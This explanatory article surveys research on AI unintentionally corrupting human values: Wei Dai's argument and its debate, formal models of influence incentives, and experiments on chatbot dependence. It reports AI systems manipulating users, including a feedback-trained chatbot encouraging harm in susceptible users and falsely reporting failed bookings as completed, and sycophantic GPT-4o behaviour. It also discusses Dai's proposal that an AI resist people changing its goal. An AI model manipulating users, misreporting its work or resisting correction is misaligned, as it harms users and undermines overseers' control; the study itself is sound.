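# Unintentional Corruption of Human Values by AI

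## Wei Dai's argument that helpful AI could corrupt human values

Unintentional corruption of human values is the proposed risk that AI systems will change what people care about for the worse, without anyone intending it. The systems need not be malicious or faulty, and they may be doing exactly what their users ask. The idea in this form comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed the early digital currency b-money in 1998 and has written about AI risk for many years. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Kokotajlo and Dai, 2019) lists it as number 16 of 26, just after "Intentional corruption of human values". Dai wrote the list alone, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later offered to maintain it and became co-author in January 2020. The entry is only a phrase, but Dai had already explained the reasoning behind it in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a short post published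 on 16 December 2018.

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its users or makers want. An aligned system can still make mistakes, and its users can want foolish things. A value is a lasting principle by which a person judges what matters, such as honesty or the welfare of animals. A preference is narrower. It is what someone would choose among given options at a given time, so a person can prefer a third drink tonight and still value sobriety. Value corruption is a change that distorts a person's values rather than improving them, and it is unintentional if no person set out to cause it. People often revise their values for good reasons, so this definition depends on what counts as distortion, and there is no agreed standard for that.

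### The argument

Dai starts from two well-known weaknesses of machine learning. The first is distributional shift, in which a system faces situations unlike those it learned from. An image classifier that learned from daytime photographs may do badly at night. The second is the adversarial example, an input, often found by search, that makes a system judge badly. A change to a picture of a panda that is too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence.

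Dai thinks people probably have both weaknesses in their moral judgment. In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People learned to judge what matters in a narrow range of situations.
2. Systems that learn this way tend to fail outside their range, and a determined search will turn up inputs that make them fail.
3. Capable AI will push people outside their range quickly, and will do a lot of searching.
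4. So even an aligned AI can corrupt human values, unless its designers take particular care to prevent it.

Dai gives little support for extending step 2 to humans, writing only that there "seems to be no reason not to expect" similar problems in people. This leaves optimists to explain why humans would be different. Several people tried, as discussed below.

Step 3 of the argument is that AI will, by default, speed up new addictions and other dangerous inventions more than it speeds up the understanding of how to live with them. Dai concedes that such inventions would arrive even without AI. As a toy example in the discussion of a companion post, Dai imagined someone bringing an aligned AI into a world without nuclear weapons. The AI is superb at weapons design and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everybody would prefer that nobody build the bomb, but if several nations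 have the AI and it serves whoever is using it, the bomb comes sooner relative to everything else. This leaves everyone worse off even though each copy of the AI is aligned.

### Four ways it could happen

In the first route, people gain power or face new situations faster than they develop morally. They are suddenly able to do things, or forced to decide things, for which their values give no answer or, in Dai's words, "essentially random answers".

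Dai gave his best illustration in reply to a commenter who held that gut instinct is the real safety check and that reflection is the dangerous part. The commenter's example was a grand theory of society that says killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age. People's gut instinct against the killing is right, even though the theory justifies it. Dai's example was someone playing a computer game on a very powerful machine who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of artificial life forms that seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether to shut the game down, and human instincts did not develop around questions like that. Doing nothing isn't a safe default either, because if the right answer is to shut the game down, leaving it on could waste a lot of resources that might have created more value elsewhere.

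The two examples are compatible. Instinct has some basis for judging mass killing, which is an old and familiar evil, but none for judging the game. Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong fairly often, and later suggested that instinct and deliberate reasoning act as checks on each other.

The second route is that AI could offer people options they find irresistible. Dai mentions more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction. AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, are an obvious candidate today. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Dai's posts for the Alignment Newsletter, gave the more extreme example of a paradise in which everyone takes side-effect-free recreational drugs all the time. He thought it unlikely that anyone there would stop to check whether this was what they had wanted.

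That last detail matters most, because addiction by itself is not value corruption. A man who plays a game for ten hours a day and hates himself for it still has good values, but his choices conflict with them. His values start to be corrupted when he no longer sees anything to regret.

A helpful AI could also corrupt its user's values while searching for what the user likes. It has to find out what the user wants, so it proposes things and watches the reaction. If it tries enough of them, some of the top scorers will be things the user would value after any amount of reflection, and others will be things the user approves of for bad reasons. The second group grows as the search widens. Dai writes that such AIs "could in effect be searching for adversarial examples on our value functions". This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the system has no influence incentive, a feature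 of its training goal that rewards it for changing the user (later researchers have modelled these incentives formally). Dai suspects that something similar already happens without AI, and that many ineffective charities may be adversarial examples against the part of the brain that estimates how much good a donation does.

Finally, an AI could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, either because the user asked for help or because the AI was sincerely trying to give it. For example, an AI helping a woman think through what she owes to future generations might draft a hundred arguments and show her the ones she is most likely to find convincing. A convincing error in engineering is eventually exposed when something like a bridge fails, but one in ethics may never be exposed that way. This differs from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with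 or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse, which tends to make people surer of what they already believe. In October 2020, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* added a version of this worry about whole societies, that persuasion tools or some other narrow form of AI could wreck a society's collective ability to work out what is true.

### When somebody means to do it

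The other neglected problem in the 2018 post is deliberate corruption of human values. In a world where many AIs serve many owners, each owner has a reason to use AI to change other people's values to the owner's advantage, even if those people lose more than the owner gains.

Dai expects manipulating people's values to be easier than defending them, because the attacker's success is easier to measure. The attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started acting in the attacker's favour, and a learning system needs a clear test like this to improve. The defender's AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to write a test for that. Cutting off all outside contact, including contact with other people, who may be repeating what an AI told them, would stunt the moral development it was supposed to protect.

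Dai adds that people with simple, settled values have an advantage in such a contest over people who are unsure. Someone who only wants to maximise the glory of their god can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind, but someone who thinks they still have moral growing to do can't. Dai also said that manipulating people whose values are very likely wrong might be acceptable, especially if they were trying to do the same. This supports the prediction that the temptation to manipulate others will be strong.

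Shah asked why value corruption deserved special attention, given that competing superintelligent systems could do all sorts of harm, as nuclear powers can now. Dai answered that AIs might settle such conflicts by merging or cooperating, but the terms would reflect who was stronger beforehand, and conflict through value corruption weakens people with complex values and moral doubts.

The defender's difficulty also applies to the unintentional case, because a well-meaning AI that wants to inform its user without manipulating them needs the same missing test.

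### Can people reason their way out?

Shah called the problems real and neglected but thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to use that reasoning to notice when something fishy is going on. Shah fully expected quick, intuitive value judgments to be horribly wrong outside current environments, but was not convinced that careful thought would be too.

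Dai granted that explicit reasoning may converge on the right answers, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But it can be wrong for a long time first, and perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever get there. Reasoning also has its own adversarial examples, which are extremely persuasive bad arguments. When intuition and reasoning disagree, people feel confused, which is a useful warning. But the two can err in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. And a person who is confused about their own values still has to act, with no obviously safe choice. Dai thought this mechanism was good enough to stop most exploitation by other humans, though Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories are possible examples of its failure. Dai thought it was unlikely to hold against much stronger optimisation.

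Shah ended up mostly agreeing, with one reservation. Human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from. This suggests that people are much more robust than classifiers. But human reasoning has succeeded mostly in fields where feedback corrects mistakes, and it is hard to say how much of that robustness extends to ethics.

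### What does the comparison add?

Another alignment researcher in the discussion accepted that some inputs make people behave badly and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values, but asked what the comparison added to these points. The details of the problem and the available solutions, the researcher argued, look quite different from those for security holes in machine learning. The solutions do seem different, since nobody can retrain an electorate the way an engineer can retrain a classifier on the pictures that fooled it.

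Dai replied that the comparison had changed an estimate of how widespread human failures are. Dai had previously pictured them as something like software bugs, with bad behaviour in rare edge cases, but now pictured people as behaving sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region, with bad behaviour all around it. If the second picture is accurate, designers should trust human approval far less than they do. The analogy doesn't establish that the region is small, which would have to be measured in people. The researcher described the remaining disagreement as mild and quantitative, and went on working on alignment.

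### Wrong by whose standard?

A commenter asked how a value system could be mistaken about itself. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong because the animal is a panda, but it is unclear what fact could make a person's values wrong when they rank one strange situation above another.

Dai first answered that value functions probably "make sense" only in a small region and behave randomly beyond it, and that it doesn't seem right to treat the random part as what someone really wants. The commenter objected that a person faced with two utterly alien situations would be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random. If an argument later persuaded the person to prefer one, the commenter added, it would more likely have changed their beliefs about the situation than their values.

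Dai then suggested that values may apply only to people's mental models of the world, not directly to the world. If so, people might be unable to model a sufficiently alien situation, which would leave them with nothing to evaluate. The weak point would then be their understanding rather than their values, but an AI could exploit it just as well. Dai offered only intuitions about the missing standard. Values that someone learned as a child about familiar things, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than values caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and random extrapolations seem closer to the cosmic ray case. Philosophical reasoning might show whether there is a right way to extend the sound parts of people's values to new cases.

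Another commenter tried to settle the matter with a dilemma. Either people can never identify the situations in which their values misfire, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and their complete values never misfired. The second inference is too quick, because people may realise they were deceived only after making a binding commitment, and if they were deceived thoroughly enough, they never realise it.

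One partial solution is to appeal to meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. A change then counts as corruption if it came about in a way the person would have rejected beforehand. This gives an AI something to consult, but the same difficulty arises because an AI can shift meta-preferences too.

### Wouldn't a clever AI see this coming?

The commenter who asked about standards also argued that if Dai can foresee the problem, a superintelligent AI surely can. If people don't want their values corrupted, the commenter reasoned, an AI aligned with them will try hard to avoid it.

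Dai gave two replies. One is that many people have never thought about value corruption or don't much mind it, and under some approaches to alignment their AI would care as little as they do. Such an AI would be misaligned with Dai's values, as the commenter said, but aligned with those of the user it works for.

The other reply, which makes the strongest argument in the exchange, concerns people who do care. An AI serving such a person will face choices it cannot settle from what it knows of their values. It can ask, but it would have to describe an unfamiliar situation, choose which considerations to mention and in what order, and perhaps teach the person a lot, and any of this may change the values it is trying to consult. A very cautious AI will freeze or make many poor but safe-looking decisions, while a less cautious one may corrupt the person despite trying hard not to. The commenter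 saw this as a lack of knowledge rather than a problem about values. That may be right, but the AI cannot get the missing knowledge by questioning the person without also influencing them, and greater intelligence helps only if it lets the AI predict the answer without asking.

### Asking idealised humans instead

Dai had proposed a way around this three days earlier, in the companion post. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to what a group of idealised humans would conclude on reflection. These could be digital emulations of human brains living together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, where they encounter nothing strange before they are ready and no outside power can manipulate them. Running such a simulation would take far too much computing power, so the AI would begin by learning from actual people instead. Once it was capable enough, it could stop relying on them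 and work out the idealised group's conclusions directly. The goal would therefore survive even if real people had become corrupted in the meantime.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah objected that real people with something at stake are often better judges than idealised ones who reason from afar. Shah gave Dai the example of Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. Dai answered that the idealised humans could choose to have any experience they thought they needed, once they found a safe way to have it, and Shah withdrew the objection.

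Shah doubted that an AI could improve on thousands of years of moral philosophy correctly, on the first try and without human feedback. Dai thought those thousands of years were a tiny amount of thinking compared with what is physically possible, and pointed out that an improvement need not be a complete solution. Shah preferred to train the people who supervise AI systems to be more careful and humble. Dai worried that these supervisors would hold enormous power, which is known to corrupt people.

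Another alarming consequence of the proposal, which Dai stated openly, is that the AI should protect itself from real people and resist any attempt they make to change its ultimate goal. This is because they might become corrupted at any time, perhaps all in the same direction and without the AI being able to tell. Many safety researchers instead want an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, a property they call corrigibility. Dai accepted that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety. But an AI with a mistaken picture of the idealised humans would resist correction just as firmly as one with an accurate picture, and the two would look much the same from the outside.

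### The problem in 2025

Dai returned to the subject in a list of neglected problems posted on 9 November 2025. The list places both intentional and unintentional manipulation under distributional shifts in human beings, alongside the power that AI might give people, for instance over space colonies or vast virtual environments. Dai writes that such power "corrupts (or reveals)", meaning that it may damage people's values or expose a dismaying nature they already had. If it only exposes that nature, protecting people's existing values from change would preserve the problem.

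The list followed an argument about priorities in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025), which divides safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can readily understand them. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand is visibly unsolved, but they may well release it with unsolved problems they don't understand. Solving the obvious problems can therefore do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the rest. Dai also concludes that making an obscure problem easy to understand is almost as good as solving it.

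Commenters doubted the premise that leaders stop for problems they understand. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". The same commenter suggested that most of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until after very capable AI arrives, as long as people can still correct it. Shah had made a similar point in 2018, saying that researchers who plan to improve safety step by step alongside capability can leave value corruption to the future. Waiting is reasonable for many problems, but it works poorly for value corruption because the values of the people who would make the corrections may have shifted by then, and they might see nothing to correct.

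## Models of how AI systems come to change what people want

Dai's four routes show how a helpful AI might change its users' values, but not when training would push a system to do so. Other researchers have since modeled this formally, and the answer depends largely on whether the system gains anything from the change.

Sometimes an AI system changes what a user wants only as a side effect, with no gain to the system. A lawyer whose AI drafts all her letters may come to like its blunt style, but the system would have scored just as well if her taste had stayed the same. In other cases, changing the user raises the system's score. If training rewards a music service for every song its listeners finish, the service will do better once they like predictable songs, because it can then guess right more often. Training will therefore favour recommendations that make people's taste more predictable,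 even if nobody at the company wanted that. A system has an influence incentive if it would score worse with users whose preferences could not change, as the music service would.

A more capable system will be better at exploiting an incentive to influence people, while influence that is only a side effect has no particular direction. But a system without such an incentive may still change people a great deal, so *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines incentives broadly enough to include side effects. Under this definition, a training goal creates an incentive for influence if every optimal way of achieving it changes the person, compared with doing nothing. Even a system rewarded only for acting at random would count if its random actions changed people.

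### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Engineers usually describe this kind of training as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the previous state and the action. A reward function scores each step, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants and stays fixed.

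Carroll and colleagues model a person whose reward function can change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible conditions of the person (each written θ, or theta), a rule for how the state and θ change after each action, and a separate reward function for each θ. The system's actions can therefore alter the person as well as the world. θ covers anything that affects how a person judges the system's actions, including beliefs and moods, so a change in θ isn't necessarily a change in values. The researchers group all these influences together because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate them.

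In their main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original self. How he scores each action depends on who he is at the time:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

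Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores, each given from his point of view at that moment. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time do roughly this. Bob gives the first conspiracy video a score of −100 and every later one 100, so influencing him earns 100(*H* − 2) over *H* steps. Leaving him alone earns 10*H*. Influence earns less over two steps (0 against 20), but more over three (100 against 30) and over any longer period. A system that looks at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he gives it higher scores once he is one.

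A defender of this scoring could answer that if the numbers are right, Bob does end up better off. This assumes that satisfaction adds up over time and that 100 points from one version of Bob are worth the same as 100 from another, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. The original Bob could also demand a penalty large enough to outweigh all the later enjoyment, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the escalation would never end.

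### Holding on to the original preferences

The obvious fix is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences. The system then gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, so it doesn't change his preferences.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy videos indefinitely. If he happened to stop believing the theories, it would lead him back to them, because each video is still worth 100 points by his initial standards. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month wouldn't necessarily help, since he would give the same answer if the system had kept him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues imagine a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns its goal from a client who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would encourage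 those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring by people's initial preferences can even push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it. A system that optimizes for his original ambition will persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, even while he scores every step at −10.

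### Shorter planning horizons

In Bob's case, a system that plans only two steps ahead will leave him alone. Some researchers had already argued for short horizons, including Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A system that plans one step ahead can't learn a kind of influence that takes five steps to carry out, and it won't accept a worse result now for a gain beyond its horizon.

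The 2024 paper includes a proof that long horizons can create an incentive to influence people. The proof covers a simplified case with two possible human conditions and a change that the system can't reverse. If the average score per step after the change is higher than anything the system could achieve without it, a long enough horizon always creates the incentive, because the system loses score only once to make the change and gains at every step afterwards.

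However, a system with a short horizon does not account for delayed harm. Clickbait raises a reader's engagement today but later destroys their trust in the recommendations. A one-step system always picks it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it, which was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A one-step system also doesn't help Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist, since the next video is worth 100 to him and silence is worth −100. So no horizon length removes every incentive for influence.

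### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight answers to the question of whose judgment an aligned system should serve.

| Goal | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
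| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in bad preferences, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
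| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of whom must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

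The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closest to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

All eight goals either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be much use. The examples are very simple, and each shows only that a definition can fail, not how often it would. But they assume that the system knows exactly what every version of the person wants and how each version comes about. Real systems have a harder task because they would have to learn this.

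Inaction is the right answer for Bob, but another example shows the trouble with it more clearly. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but once she has exercised she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana, and few would want it to convert Bob, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases the same way, so explaining why Bob's change is corrupt requires something besides the scores.

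### What makes a change corrupt?

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and manipulation. They think any ethical account of the difference needs meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a man with racist instincts may wish he didn't have them, so a change that removes them gives him a preference he wanted. They also argue that people have preferences about how their preferences are changed. An AI that removed the man's racist instincts with subliminal messages would have given him the right preference in the wrong way, partly because he couldn't correctly understand why he now had it.

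Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also point out that philosophers who appeal to what a person would want after calm, informed reflection are relying on a meta-preference for calm reflection. Some people feel instead that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

Cases are difficult when the person comes to endorse the change afterwards. Alice, another of Carroll's examples, has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant, whose training rewards her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

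If we judge a change in someone's values by whether they approve of it afterwards, any manipulation thorough enough to win their approval is acceptable. Using their earlier objection instead would rule out some improvements as well as manipulation. For example, a bigot who would have refused to be talked out of his contempt for his neighbours may be very glad of the change ten years later.

A better test is whether the person would still endorse the change after learning how it came about. The former bigot could learn how friendships and arguments changed his mind and have no complaint. Alice might well be furious to learn that her assistant had played down the risks because that kept her satisfied. Since an AI can shift meta-preferences too, this test works best when the person has some standards that the AI can't influence. Someone who consults an assistant about everything may have few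 such standards.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on how they do it. One rule requires that, at the end of the period, the person would approve of what happened. Alice's assistant would meet this requirement. Another rule forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The assistant would have broken this rule if it had misled Alice about her health. But the rule deliberately leaves out moral disagreement, so it does not protect against Dai's persuasive but mistaken moral arguments.

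Their proposal of "bounded influence" limits the amount of change instead. It compares the preferences that a person would be expected to have at time *t* under the system's policy, π, with those expected under a baseline policy, π₀. With *d* as a measure of distance and E for the expected value, the gap is:

Δ(*t*) = *d*( E[θ at *t* under π], E[θ at *t* under π₀] )

The system must then meet two conditions:

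Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

Here δ is a cap on the gap at any one step, and *B* is the total budget up to the final step, *T*.

Suppose a woman's taste for long articles would stay at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the baseline, and a news app lowers it to 0.5. The gap is 0.1, so the app passes if the cap is 0.2. But the gap is counted again at every step while it lasts. If the budget is 3, the app uses it up after 30 steps and must return her to the baseline. The same would happen if the app had raised her taste to 0.7, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. The formula also compares averages, so it could miss a system that pushed people at random towards opposite extremes.

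Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but leave the general choice open. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable for people whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Under that baseline, helping someone quit gambling uses up the budget just as getting them hooked does. In other settings it is unclear what no intervention would mean, since a news feed has to put something at the top. Once people have grown up with AI, nobody can observe what they would have wanted without it. Picking a baseline therefore requires deciding which ways of developing are legitimate, which is most of the original problem.

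### A chatbot trained on approval

In the examples so far, the researchers chose numbers that made influencing people a successful strategy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such a strategy would emerge on its own from ordinary training. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, to get thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models.

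In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, about harmful things they were tempted to do. Some users, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave it high ratings when it encouraged them. The rest were independent-minded and preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the groups apart from cues in the conversation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it encouraged the harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to treat the groups differently, but doing so earned the most approval.

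The harm was also hard to detect and prevent. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the total. A filter that removed harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but it backfired in a booking task. The chatbot had been telling users that failed bookings had gone through, and with the filter it learned to talk them out of booking instead.

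The simulation shows a system learning to exploit weaknesses that people already have. It doesn't show values changing, because the researchers fixed in advance what each kind of user would reward. The users were also simulated, but ratings of actual conversations, discussed below, provide some evidence on whether real people reward such advice.

A milder case soon followed in a real product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, according to company statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.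 This evidence does not show that the model singled out vulnerable users.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people later regret, just as a longer horizon discourages clickbait. But if Carroll's analysis is right, this weighting also increases the incentive to change what satisfies them.

### Cultural drift

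Values may also shift across a whole society without any AI system benefiting. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human interests partly because it depends on people to create it and pass it on, so customs that ruin their followers tend to die out. As AI systems produce more of the stories, arguments and jokes, and increasingly respond to them, this dependence weakens and culture may drift away from human values.

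AI already shows some sign of affecting culture in ways no individual user would notice. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which access to generative AI improved people's individual creative work but made the group's work less diverse. This is a loss of variety in what people produce, which is very different from a loss of values.

The best objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that culture has always drifted. Most people today are glad to have abandoned their ancestors' views on slavery, and those ancestors might have called the change corruption. So drift alone is not evidence of harm. Defenders of the argument can reply that they worry about losing a check on harmful customs, whichever way culture is moving. But the check was never very strong. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries, and mothers who had suffered it passed it on to their daughters. If human culture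 could sustain that without AI, losing the check may do less harm than Kulveit and colleagues fear. The stronger part of their case may be speed, because customs that once took generations to spread gave people more time to notice the damage and object.

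## Experiments with chatbots and social media feeds

Unlike the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, real people can change their preferences. Several teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots or social media feeds and compared what they wanted or thought afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups initially alike on average, so a later difference is probably due to the AI. The experiments measured preferences, opinions and judgments about particular cases, but none tracked a person's values over time.

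### Liking an AI less while wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may still feel drawn to slot machines long after playing has stopped being fun. Wanting that persists without liking can be a sign of dependence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendly chatbot can make wanting and liking diverge.

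The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Pushing the model one way along this direction made it joke more, claim feelings and experiences, and show more interest in the user, while pushing it the other way made it formal and cold. They tested five settings from −1 to 1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half of them about emotional and personal topics and half about UK policy. A smaller trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and questioned them again a month later.

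In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because people had gradually come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. But wanting, measured by how sad participants said they were each week that the week's conversations had finished, grew faster with warmer models. After a month, users of the warm versions rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than users of the cold ones did. In the smaller trial, a single session had no detectable effect on this rating, so the preference seems to come from repeated use.

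The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The trial paid them to keep chatting, so it couldn't show how many would have come back on their own. As one test of behaviour, the trial let people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as in a single-session trial, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

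Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI had risen or fallen. About 23% wanted the AI more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Some people would fall into that group through noise alone, so comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern.

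Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and were lower at the warmest setting, 1, perhaps because people are uneasy when a machine expresses its feelings so strongly. When the researchers placed 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, not far from the peak. A company could end up near the peak without aiming at dependence, by choosing the version that people like best in a short test. This would be an influence incentive as described above, since people's later demand depends partly on what they have been using.

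A month of warm conversation with a chatbot did not discernibly improve people's psychosocial health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, neither distinguishable from chance. A standard deviation is a common measure of how much people differ from one another. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. This may be because the policy conversations helped, rather than because the emotional ones did harm.

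The best reason to regard the new demand as a distortion is that participants wanted more of something that did them no measurable good and had become less appealing than it was at first. Still, four weeks is a short time for loneliness to ease, and the change was in their preference for a certain kind of company. Users of the warm versions also became about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious, though most still doubted it. This could eventually affect people's values, because those who think a machine can suffer may come to feel they have obligations to it.

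### Whom people choose to confide in

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), working with OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both an AI and a human. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

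The change depended on what people had talked about. The researchers gave some participants personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about anything.

| Assigned topic | Chose an AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

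Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without AI. But people with non-personal topics hardly changed, which suggests that personal conversation caused the shift. The open-ended group, whose members were not told to confide in the chatbot, is closest to ordinary use. They turned towards AI clearly more than the non-personal group did, but the difference in how far the two groups turned away from humans was not clear once the researchers allowed for chance.

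The dropout is a serious weakness. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, mostly because the others had skipped daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked confiding in a machine may have been more likely to quit, which would exaggerate the rise. At the outset, 31.6% of the personal group chose an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely leave so large a gap among this many people, and uneven dropout may explain it. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences, but this can't fully correct for people who left. All the figures are also self-reported, and the researchers didn't check whom participants actually went to after a bad day.

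Shi and colleagues also ran two short laboratory experiments and analyzed data from 944 people. Each person recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human.

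Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked with a stranger and were then readier to do it again, rather than from a strong pull towards AI. About 68% of the AI group had wanted to talk with an AI to begin with, and that share barely changed after the conversation. In the human group, about 62% had initially wanted an AI, and that share fell by roughly 17 points. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly between the two occasions. Talking with either people or AI can become a habit, but the important difference outside the laboratory is that an AI is always available and a willing human listener often isn't.

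These changes could be reasonable learning rather than corruption. After talking with the AI, people raised their estimate of its emotional support by about one point on a seven-point scale and found it less judgmental than they had expected. Those who had originally wanted a human came to rate the AI's support as highly as people who had wanted the AI rated it beforehand. Someone who expected the AI to be useless and found it helpful has a good reason to change their mind, and may value friendship as much as ever.

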